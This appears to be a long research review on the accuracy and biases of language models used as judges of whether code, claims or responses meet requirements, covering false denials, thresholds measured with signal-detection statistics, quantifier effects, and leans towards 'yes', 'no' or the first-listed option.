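| The program breaks a rule that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
| The program fails a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |

The models mostly claimed functional faults that the code did not have, and rarely complained about speed, style or rounding. GPT-4o sometimes answered "no" and then wrote an explanation that supported "yes". A second copy of GPT-4o, used as a checker, found about 57 such cases, compared with nearly 1,100 false denials by GPT-4o under the same two prompts.

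A strict judge can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program with the longest prompt, it identified the right kind of bug, out of six broad kinds, 59% of the time on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP. An engineer who relied on its explanations would therefore often look for the wrong kind of bug.

Some of the "false" denials may be defensible, because a plain-English description can allow several behaviours and the reference solution implements only one. Benchmarks also contain errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that the reference solutions to 59 of the 460 problems in a different benchmark, CoderEval, failed the benchmark's own tests. They removed those problems before testing any judges.

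Their results also show that models are not always strict when they check short functions against descriptions. GPT-4-turbo, the best of their eight judges, passed 50% of the wrong implementations. Language models wrote all the candidate programs except the human reference solutions, so the wrong ones may have looked more plausible than reference code with a bug inserted. Models also leaned towards "met" on the C programs that Bayer and colleagues used. Those programs were often long, which may have made faults easier to overlook, and the properties were exact, which may have made it harder to invent a requirement. This explanation is untested because nobody has run the same models and prompts on both kinds of material.

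### Two prompts and a filter

Jin and Chen tried two prompts that drop the request for a fix and ask for the analysis before the verdict. In the first, the model lists everything the program must do to meet the requirement, marks each item as satisfied or not, and then gives its verdict. In the second, it summarises what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point.

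On HumanEval, GPT-4o's confirmation accuracy rose from 52.4% with the bare prompt to 72.0% with the list of obligations and 85.4% with the comparison. Each of these two prompts raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. But listing obligations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%, and Claude correctly confirmed one fewer of the 40 programs in QuixBugs. Comparing behaviours lowered Gemini's accuracy on MBPP from 66.5% to 62.5% and left Claude's on HumanEval unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy may have dropped because it listed obligations that the description doesn't contain and then judged programs against them.

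This test again used only correct programs, so the scores would also rise if the new prompts merely made the models more willing to say "yes". The models would then accept more faulty programs. Jin and Chen did not test these two prompts on the faulty programs in their second study.

There they tested a filter instead, which uses the model's proposed fix as evidence about its verdict. When the model denies a program and offers a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. What happens next depends on the results:

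- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix changed nothing, so the filter changes the verdict to "met".
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the "correction" broke a working program, and the verdict again becomes "met".
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the denial stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and asks the model again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests. If that settles nothing, the denial stands.

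The average false denial rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False confirmations rose slightly in most cases, because some faulty programs pass the available tests. On QuixBugs, four of the five models each accepted one more faulty program.

The improvement is large, but it comes from running the code, and a developer with tests this good could run them on the original program and skip the judge. The filter is more useful as evidence that the models' objections were unfounded, since their own repairs often left the program's behaviour unchanged. With the tests, GPT-4o still rejected 40% of the correct MBPP programs. The method also doesn't apply to most of the requirements discussed so far, because a design for a spacecraft or a loan application can't be executed.

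### True claims about grammar

GPT-5.2, a newer model, showed a similar tendency on material unrelated to code. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes took 235 statements from articles on the theory of syntax and paired each with a false counterpart. One true statement is that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative". GPT-5.2 judged each statement separately, without access to the articles.

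The model confirmed 52% of the true statements, which the articles had reported as fact, and wrongly rejected the other 48%. It denied 92% of the false ones. When a program created the false versions by adding "not", the figures were almost the same, at 51.5% confirmed and 89% denied.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the gap more to caution than to lack of knowledge, and their other conditions support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 judged the statements in lists of ten, its confirmation accuracy rose to 68.5% and its denial accuracy fell to 80.9%. Its ability to distinguish true from false statements (d′) hardly changed, at about 1.5 for single statements and 1.4 for lists, but its bias against answering "true" (c) fell from 0.7 to 0.2. The list format may not have caused this shift, because the list prompt also included an instruction to allow for interpretations that depend on a particular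 theory.

In a third condition, GPT-5.2 saw a true statement beside its false counterpart and had to choose the more accurate one. It was correct in 73% to 81% of pairs, depending on the kind of false statement and on which statement came first. Its accuracy on single statements was 72%, but choosing from a pair is easier because it needs no threshold. Signal-detection theory predicts about 85% for a judge with a d′ of 1.5, so the pairs did not reveal any hidden knowledge.

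This experiment is weaker evidence about requirement verification than the code studies, because the model had to rely on memory. A model that has never encountered the relevant fact about Warlpiri has some reason to doubt a claim about *all* of its intransitive verbs, since one exception would make the claim false. The prompt also didn't allow the answer "I don't know", so confirmation accuracy depends partly on what was in GPT-5.2's training data.

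### Instructions that a response had followed

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a high rate of false denials even when the judge had all the information it needed. They used IFEval, a set of writing instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models wrote the responses, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reported which requirements each response had broken.

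On a subset of 300 responses, the judge wrongly flagged 52% of the requirements that were met when it reported problems in its own words, and 60.5% when it had to pick broken requirements from a fixed set of labels. Its confirmation accuracy was therefore about 0.48 and 0.40, respectively. The 52% is approximate because a keyword table matched the judge's complaints to requirements, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any of three runs. That lenient counting can't explain the 60.5%, for which a requirement had to be flagged in a majority of the runs.

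The judge wrongly flagged 55% of the met requirements when asked whether a response was good, and 40.5% when asked whether the response satisfied every requirement in the instruction. A vague standard seems to give a judge more room to object, but 40.5% is still high for rules that a short program can check.

Missing evidence also produces false denials. Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge 1,100 factual claims with and without the documents that were supposed to support them. The judge denied 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Its balanced accuracy with the document was 0.795, which implies that it confirmed about 26% of the unsupported claims, so with the evidence available it erred more towards "met" than "unmet". It erred in the other direction on news summaries, where it had to list errors instead of judging one claim at a time. Even with the full article,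 it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and missed 16% of the incorrect ones.

Darm and colleagues relied on an engineer to recheck false denials, but an automated system may not have one. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge's reports to the models that had written the responses, had them revise their responses once, and ran the IFEval checker again. Before revision, the responses met 84% of the 1,664 requirements in the full set.

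| What the writing model received | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A list of the requirements that the checker found broken | 90% |

The judge that saw only the response could not know the requirements, and its reports led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were broken by edits meant to fix something else. The judge that saw the instruction did far less damage, but met requirements that it wrongly flagged were still 2.8 times as likely to end up broken as those it did not flag. Its reports worked hardly any better than a bare instruction to revise.

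### Specialised checkers and newer judges

Models trained to mark answers can also be very strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic marking used in training language models, concludes that most model-based markers lean towards acceptance, but describes AceMath-7B-RM, which scores mathematical answers, as a clear exception. It rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of 0.9, so the model distinguishes correct from wrong responses well but has a high threshold for accepting them. However, the wrong responses were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

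An average rate can also hide a few checks that have failed completely. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote small programs to check AI agents' work instead of judging it themselves. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every piece of work they saw, good or bad. In one batch, about a third of the 222 checkers did this. Finding and repairing the broken checkers would fix the problem, while lowering the threshold for every checker would do little.

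The strongest recent judges are more accurate overall, which limits how often they can err in either direction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs, each made up of a requirement and either a research report or the record of a coding agent's session. Humans had labeled whether the work met the requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on the reports, 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on the coding sessions, 89.4%.

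These scores are not split by verdict, but they do limit how low the accuracy on either verdict can be. If the balanced accuracy is B, neither accuracy can be lower than 2B − 1, its value if the other were perfect. Gemini's confirmation accuracy on the reports was therefore at least 89%, and GPT-5.4's on the coding sessions at least 79%. Both minimums are far above GPT-4o's 12% on MBPP. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strictest models in the code experiments, scored 51.6% on the reports, which is close to chance.

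Peng and colleagues first removed the requirements that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check from the material, about 6% of the total. This gave their judges fewer chances to read unstated demands into a requirement.

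## Is confirming a requirement harder than denying it?

Neither verdict is harder in general. Llama-3.1-8B confirmed most of the unmet requirements in the spacecraft test and rejected most of the correct programs in MBPP, so one model can fail badly in either direction. Which verdict is harder depends on the wording of the requirement, the number of conditions in it, how visible the violation is and how much evidence the model needs.

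### "Every" and "at least one"

Suppose a space station has 50 sensors. To confirm "every sensor has a backup", a judge has to find a backup for each of the 50, but one sensor without a backup is enough to deny it. If the requirement is "at least one sensor has a backup", the judge can confirm it after finding one backup but has to check all 50 sensors to deny it. Logicians call expressions like "every" and "at least one" quantifiers, and they determine how much of a description a judge has to read before giving either verdict.

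| Requirement | Needed to confirm it | Needed to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensor has a backup | a backup for all 50 | one sensor without a backup |
| Not every sensor has a backup | one sensor without a backup | a backup for all 50 |
| At least one sensor has a backup | one sensor with a backup | no backup for any of the 50 |
| No sensor has a backup | no backup for any of the 50 | one sensor with a backup |
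| At least 40 sensors have a backup | 40 sensors with a backup | 11 sensors without a backup |

Negating a requirement swaps the work needed to confirm it with the work needed to deny it. It also reverses the correct verdict, so judging the same case takes the same amount of work. If only sensor 17 lacks a backup, a model has to find sensor 17 either to deny "every sensor has a backup" or to confirm "not every sensor has a backup". If the model gets one of these right and the other wrong, the amount of searching can't be the reason.

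*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these rules to check claims about large collections of customer reviews. A language model reads the reviews one at a time until the system can settle the claim. A single review can confirm that "some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad", but the model may have to read the whole collection to deny it. For a claim about *all* the reviews, the system can avoid reading everything by taking a random sample and confirming the claim if the share of all reviews that fit it is almost certainly within a set tolerance of 100%. That may be good enough for restaurant reviews, but with a tolerance of 1%, the system could confirm that every sensor in a station has a backup when ten of the 1,000 sensors lack one.

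A single counterexample can also be hard to find. "Every sensor has a backup" contains a second, implicit quantifier, because each sensor needs *some* component as its backup. Unless the description lists backups sensor by sensor, showing that sensor 17 has none requires ruling out every other component on the station. Language models are bad at this kind of search. They did poorly on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect information left out of a text, and they did worse when there were fewer omissions. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. This suggests that an engineer could help a judge by giving it a table with an empty "backup" cell instead of a paragraph that never mentions a backup.

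### How small errors add up

Many requirements join several conditions with "and", so to confirm one, the judge has to find that every condition holds. A toy model shows how this can change whether confirming or denying is less accurate. Suppose a requirement has n conditions, and a judge checks each one independently and denies the requirement if it objects to any of them. With probability a, the judge wrongly objects to a condition that holds. When the requirement is unmet, exactly one condition fails, and the judge notices the failure with probability d (unrelated to d′).

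The judge confirms a met requirement only if it makes no false objection to any of the n conditions:

confirmation accuracy = (1 − a)^n

It confirms an unmet requirement only if it misses the violation and makes no false objection to the other n − 1 conditions:

denial accuracy = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − a)^(n−1)

The table shows the results for a judge that wrongly objects to 5% of the conditions that hold and notices 60% of violations.

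| Conditions (n) | Confirmation accuracy | Denial accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.20 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 | +0.21 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.67 | +0.70 |

The judge is worse at denying when there are five conditions and worse at confirming when there are ten, with the switch between six and seven. It treats each condition the same way throughout, but a tester who calculated c would conclude that the judge had gone from lenient to strict. A difference in c between two tests may therefore come from the number of conditions in the requirements.

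The rise in denial accuracy is not an improvement either. Youden's J, the sum of the two accuracies minus one, simplifies to (d − a)(1 − a)^(n−1), so here each extra condition reduces it by 5%. With ten conditions, in about a fifth of the correct denials the judge missed the real violation and objected only to conditions that were met.

For "at least one" requirements, the two formulas swap. The judge now searches n candidates for one that qualifies and may wrongly accept any that don't, so false confirmations become more likely as n grows.

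Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar structure. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks where all of a customer's criteria had to hold. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one criterion, and the models could always see a review that revealed the problem. They rejected 99% to 100% of the wrong recommendations. But when the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks supposedly behind it, they also rejected more of the correct ones. In the worst case, false denials rose from 58% to 96%. The toy model predicts this pattern when d is close to 1 and the judge has a growing number of statements to object to. The experiment isn't a direct test of that prediction, though, because the number of criteria stayed the same, and the two Claude models barely changed.

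The toy model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. The checking programs in *VerifierBench* accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. These rates resemble the bottom rows of the table but had a different cause. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools left out one that the task allowed, and this single unjustified condition made it reject all nine valid solutions. Errors may also cluster within a single judgement. If a judge's false objections always occurred together, its confirmation accuracy would stay at 1 − a however many conditions there were.

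The probability of noticing a violation may also fall as the material gets longer. In Bayer and colleagues' study, models missed more violations in long C programs, whereas the toy model with a fixed d predicts fewer misses.

### When the violation is not the obvious part

How often a judge notices a violation depends on where it is. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested this with scientific claims. They treat a claim as a set of constraints and distinguish three ways of judging it:

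- Under the *closed-world* rule, the judge accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint.
- Under the *open-world* rule, the judge rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it.
- In *salient-constraint checking*, the judge accepts a claim if the evidence supports its most prominent constraint, and ignores the rest.

The first two rules give different verdicts when the evidence doesn't address the requirement. The closed-world rule then counts the requirement as unmet, as Darm and colleagues did when labelling their spacecraft requirements. The third rule is a shortcut that existing tests can't detect, because test designers usually make a false claim by changing one conspicuous detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A judge that checks only that detail gives the same verdict as one that checks everything.

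Liu and colleagues therefore wrote false claims whose most prominent part was true. They used three datasets of claims: NLI4CT on breast cancer trials, SCITAB on tables in computer science papers, and SciVer on charts. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the evidence, then three statements that each combined at least two facts, then three broader conclusions. It then made one of the combined statements or conclusions false and wrote a new claim from it, leaving the five facts unchanged. In one example, a trial accepted only Japanese women with a certain type of tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim described the tumour correctly but said that women could enrol regardless of geographic or ethnic background.

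One of the authors checked the results and kept 583 of the 685 hard false claims, discarding most of the others as ambiguous. Eight proprietary models then judged these claims along with about 200 true claims and 200 ordinary false ones from each dataset. On every dataset, all eight denied a smaller share of the hard false claims than of the ordinary ones, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The table shows the results for two of the models.

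| Dataset and model | True claims confirmed | Ordinary false claims denied | Hard false claims denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Trials: Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Tables: GPT-5.4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Tables: Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.0% | 89.0% | 74.0% |
| Charts: GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Charts: Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

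On all three datasets, Gemini was better at denying than confirming when the false claims were ordinary, but worse at denying when they were hard. A tester could therefore report either confirming or denying as Gemini's weakness, depending on how they wrote the false claims. GPT-5.4 was better at denying with both kinds of false claims on every dataset.

The hard claims tend to be longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the drop. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style, the models denied almost as many as before. Larger models helped only partly. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested in its family, denied 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4% of the hard ones.

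Another experiment looked at why models miss these violations. Listing the relevant facts for them didn't consistently help, so finding the facts was probably not the main difficulty. Adding statements that combined the facts helped somewhat, and adding the broader conclusions brought accuracy close to 100% for trials and tables. This suggests that the models had trouble putting facts together. But the conclusions include the statement that a false claim distorts, so in the last version of the task the models mostly had to compare two sentences.

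The results on hard claims suggest that models usually look at the less prominent parts of a claim too but notice violations there less often. In the toy model, this is a lower d for less visible violations. This account is simpler than that of Liu and colleagues, who treat the drop on hard claims as evidence that salient-constraint checking is the models' default. Their conclusion is too strong, because a judge that ignored everything except the prominent constraint would accept nearly all the hard false claims. GPT-5.4 rejected about nine out of ten of them, and even the lowest score, GPT-4o-mini's on charts, was 51%.

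*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that judges deny fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible. Confirmation accuracy instead rose as the problems got easier. Both patterns held when Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of 15 models with different prompts.

### Threshold or ability?

Gemini confirms more true claims than GPT-5.4 but also more false ones, so it could just have a lower threshold for confirming. Liu and colleagues conclude that model families differ in their thresholds, not in their underlying reasoning ability. Their main evidence is a ROC curve, which plots confirmation accuracy against the false-confirmation rate. Raising a judge's threshold moves it along its curve, reducing both correct and false confirmations. A judge that is better at telling true claims from false ones has a higher curve, with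 more correct confirmations at the same false-confirmation rate.

Gemini 3.0 Flash received five prompts. The baseline asked whether the evidence supported the claim. An open-world prompt told the model not to reject a claim solely because evidence was missing, and a closed-world prompt told it to reject a claim if any part lacked support. The other two prompts also told the model to split the claim into smaller claims before applying one of these rules.

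The five results formed a smooth curve, from most lenient to strictest: open-world with splitting, open-world, baseline, closed-world, and closed-world with splitting. The stricter prompts made Gemini deny more hard false claims but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any of these changes, lay on the same curve, near Gemini's results with the closed-world prompts.

Part of this movement may come from judges applying the open-world rule correctly, rather than from a change of threshold in the usual sense. A hard false claim is defined as one that the evidence contradicts, so a judge should reject it under both rules. But one published example generalizes a model's advantage at a single noise level in a chart to most of the chart "without sufficient visual support". If some of the hard claims are unsupported but not contradicted, a judge told to follow the open-world rule is right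 to accept them.

The published accuracies allow a broader test of the conclusion. For four of the eight models, the table gives d′ and then c, calculated from accuracy on the true claims and on the hard false ones.

| Model | Trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 / +0.2 | 2.0 / +0.3 | 1.3 / +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 / +0.2 | 1.9 / +0.3 | 1.0 / +0.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 / −0.2 | 1.8 / −0.2 | 1.0 / −0.2 |
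| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.7 / +0.1 | 0.4 / −0.2 |

Claude and Gemini fit the conclusion well, since their d′ values are almost the same on each dataset and their c values have opposite signs. The other two models don't fit. GPT-4o-mini has a much lower d′ than GPT-5.4, so at least some of these models differ in ability. GPT-5.4's d′ is also about 0.3 higher than Gemini's on all three datasets. With about 200 claims of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so a gap of 0.3 on one dataset could be chance, but the same gap on all three is less likely to be.

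The ordinary false claims give another reason to doubt the threshold account. On those, Gemini's d′ is higher than GPT-5.4's for tables (2.4 against 2.2) and charts (1.8 against 1.6), but on the hard claims it is lower for both. A difference in thresholds alone would not reverse the order. Gemini seems to be worse than GPT-5.4 specifically at detecting the less obvious violations.

The study's analysis of the models' written reasoning also suggests that a difference in threshold may not be the whole explanation. An LLM judge scored how thoroughly each model checked the constraints in the claims about trials. On the hard false claims, Claude scored 89 out of 100, GPT-5-mini 88 and Gemini 85. If Claude does check more of each claim, it differs from Gemini in how it evaluates claims as well as in how cautious it is. But the differences are small, and the judge's scores agreed only moderately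 with a human's. Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's caution to safety training but did not test that explanation.

Strict prompts can also produce correct denials for the wrong reasons, as in the toy model. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 198 difficult science questions. With the baseline prompt, it rejected 75 of its 129 wrong answers but identified the mistake in only 19. With the closed-world prompt, it rejected 88 and identified the mistake in 24, so most of the additional rejections came without finding the mistake. The model also rejected 30 of its 69 correct answers with the closed-world prompt, up from 26 with the baseline.

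Other studies have found that a model's threshold for saying yes can vary separately from its ability to tell cases apart. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a tool made sense in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Within most model families, larger models were better at telling good uses from bad ones, but size did not determine the threshold. Of two versions of Mistral-Small-24B released months apart, one was reluctant to approve actions and the other was quick to approve them. Changing a model's internal activity shifted its threshold without significantly changing its ability to tell good uses from bad. Deciding when to act is a different task from checking a requirement, but this study separates threshold from ability more cleanly than Liu and colleagues' test does.

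Recent judges can also be similarly accurate but differ widely in how much they lean towards confirming or denying. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are false confirmations, fell by 28.9 points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. These figures need some care because the judges made so few errors that a handful of verdicts can change the share substantially, and because the "correct" label for most answers came from agreement among the judges.

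Models can also have a similar leaning but different ability. In a pilot test for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Each called at most 16% of the AI messages AI-written, so all of them leaned heavily towards "human". But the area under the ROC curve, calculated from their confidence ratings, was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, and between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, which a change in the threshold for answering "AI" can neither cause nor fix.

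Llama-3.1-8B is a possible example of the threshold moving a long way while d′ stays about the same. On the spacecraft requirements, its d′ was about 1.2 and its c was −1.3. On MBPP, with the verdict-only prompt in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the values were about 1.1 and +1.2. Taken at face value, the model was equally good at telling met requirements from unmet ones in both tests, but it was very lenient in the first and very strict in the second. However, the tests differ in almost everything else, including whether the model could reason before answering. The match in d′ may be a coincidence, since the model's d′ was only 0.8 on HumanEval with the same verdict-only prompt.

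## Does the model lean towards a verdict or towards a word?

Most tests have a judge decide whether a requirement is met and end with the instruction "answer yes or no". "Yes" then means "met" and is also the first option listed. A judge that confirms too many requirements on such a test may be accepting too little evidence, favouring the word "yes", or favouring the first option. The test can't distinguish these faults because all three produce the same answers.

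Changing the question distinguishes a lenient judge from one that favours the word "yes" and one that favours an answer's position in the instruction. If a tester asks whether the requirement is *violated*, a lenient judge says "no" too often because it still treats most requirements as met. A judge that favours "yes" reports violations that don't exist. If the instruction becomes "answer no or yes", only the judge that favours a position should change its answers.

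### Separating the word from the verdict

Hasan and colleagues tested how 29 models reason with words like "probably", using both kinds of question ("Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?"). For example, from "Savir is probably going to be at the party", it follows that Savir might be there but not that Savir is certain to be there. A conclusion that follows corresponds to a requirement that is met, although the task is logic and not requirement checking.

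Call confirmation accuracy minus denial accuracy the gap. A lean towards a verdict pushes the gap the same way for both questions, whereas a lean towards a word pushes it in opposite directions, so

verdict lean = (gap on ordinary question + gap on reversed question) / 2

word lean = (gap on ordinary question − gap on reversed question) / 2

A positive verdict lean favours "it follows", and a positive word lean favours "yes". Each pair in the table lists accuracy on confirmations, then on denials, in percent. The word leans match the bias scores that Hasan and colleagues report, and the verdict leans come from the same four accuracies.

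| Model | Ordinary question | Reversed question | Verdict lean | Word lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 81 / 45 | 62 / 22 | +38 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95 / 35 | 9 / 94 | −13 | +73 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 41 / 91 | 86 / 17 | +10 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 / 87 | 76 / 25 | +27 | −25 |

On the ordinary question, Gemma and DeepSeek both look lenient. When the question is reversed, Gemma still accepts too many conclusions, but DeepSeek keeps saying "yes", which now means it rejects nearly all of them. Granite looks strict on the ordinary question, but the reversed question shows that it mostly says "no". Opus looks balanced on the ordinary question only because its lean towards a verdict and its lean towards a word cancel out.

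Fifteen of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", with word leans from +84 to −66. Size doesn't predict the direction, even within one family. Among the Qwen3 models, the lean was +84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −57 at 4 billion, +28 at 8 billion and −39 at 14 billion. Hasan and colleagues also scored each model on the answer word it handled worse, and only nine of the 29 got more than half of those questions right.

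The verdict leans are less certain than the word leans. The conclusions that don't follow come from only three patterns of inference, so a positive verdict lean could mean those patterns are hard rather than that the model accepts conclusions on weak evidence. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

### A reported preference for "no"

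People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o. The nine tasks all used legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some needed little law, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Braun worded each of 7,595 questions in five ways:

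- *Neutral choice:* What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- *Plain yes-or-no:* Is this clause valid?
- *Agreement:* Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- *Negated agreement:* Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- *Disagreement:* Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In the first four versions, the first option or "yes" means the clause is valid, although "yes" is ambiguous after "don't you agree". In the last version, "no" means it is valid.

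Braun's baseline for "no" was the number of times a model chose the second option in the neutral version. In English, "no" answers exceeded that baseline by 31% to 203% with the plain question, by 29% to 187% with "do you agree" and by 21% to 148% with "don't you agree". With "do you disagree", they exceeded it by 6% to 292% for four of the five models, even though "no" now meant agreement. For the fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, they were 83% below it. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, which differs from both the human habit of agreeing and a habit of disagreeing.

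The counts don't support that conclusion, because the baseline was already lopsided. In the neutral version, the models chose the first option for 52% to 88% of the English questions, though it was right for only about half. One task asked whether a contract clause restricts a party from approaching the other side's customers. All five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, half of which contained no such restriction. With the plain yes-or-no question, they got 94% to 98% of the clauses right. "No" answers rose from zero to about half because the models now correctly classified most of the clauses without a restriction.

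The baseline is also the wrong one for the "disagree" question. The 292% increase in Gemma's "no" answers was a rise from a baseline of 409 to 1,605. But "no" now expressed the first option, which Gemma had chosen 2,985 times in the neutral version, so if Gemma had been consistent, it would have said "no" far more often than it did. The same is true of the other four models.

A fairer test compares "do you agree" with "do you disagree", because a consistent model should say "no" to exactly one of the two. Across both questions, four models answered "no" 35% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 51% of the time. Braun's appendix gives enough detail to calculate both leans for the English tasks, where "met" means that the text belongs to the category in question.

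| Model | "Do you agree" | "Do you disagree" | Verdict lean | Word lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 / 57 | 42 / 60 | +8 | +26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 72 / 88 | 22 / 79 | −36 | +20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98 / 47 | 60 / 65 | +23 | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 / 93 | 5 / 89 | −54 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 74 / 90 | 65 / 78 | −14 | −2 |

Four models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o had almost no preference between the words. Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o said "no" too often when asked whether they agreed, but they were leaning towards denial, since they kept denying when denial required answering "yes". The plain question has no reversed version, so the same calculation isn't possible for it.

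In German and Polish, the wording changed many answers, but not in a consistent direction. With the plain question in German, "no" answers rose by 132% for Llama-3.1-8B and 220% for Mistral but fell by 24% for GPT-4o. In Polish, they fell by 29% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose for the other four models. The German results also show that a count of answer words reveals little on its own. "Yes" meant that a clause was void, and only 37 of the 755 clauses were. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 43% to 92% when it began answering "no" to nearly everything, but it then found only 4 of the 37 void clauses.

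The experiment has other limits, most of which Braun acknowledges. It used only legal texts, one wording for each version, and models from 2024 and early 2025. The instruction always put "yes" before "no", so any bias towards "yes" in the table could be a bias towards the first option.

### Adding the order of the options

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied the order as well as the question. The study gave ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 moral dilemmas, such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Different reasoning settings brought the total to 23 model versions, tested over 1.35 million trials. The study tested moral judgement rather than compliance checking. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the results can show that a model contradicts itself but not that it is too lenient or too strict.

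Each dilemma offers two courses of action, one that serves the greater good and one that follows a moral rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course and, separately, whether it opposed it. Half the prompts listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. For each order, take the share of answers that favour the course when "yes" expresses support for it, and subtract the share when "no" does. The result, d, is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for one that always says "yes" and −1 for one that always says "no". Then

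word pull = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position pull = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d of −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first. Its word pull was therefore −0.70, towards "no", and its position pull was −0.21, towards the option listed last. If "yes" had always been listed first, the whole −0.91 would have looked like word pull.

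A model may also say "yes" because of a third lean, towards affirming whatever the question asks. To measure this lean separately, Huang had models answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, then swapped the letters and their order. A model with this lean tends to approve when asked whether it approves and oppose when asked whether it opposes. Huang calls this "verdict attachment", although the model's judgement of the case changes with the question. In a requirement check, such a model would tend to say "met" when asked whether a requirement is met and "violated" when asked whether it is violated. The leans towards a word in the two earlier tables may partly reflect this tendency.

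| Model, without reasoning | d with "yes" first | Word pull | Position pull | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

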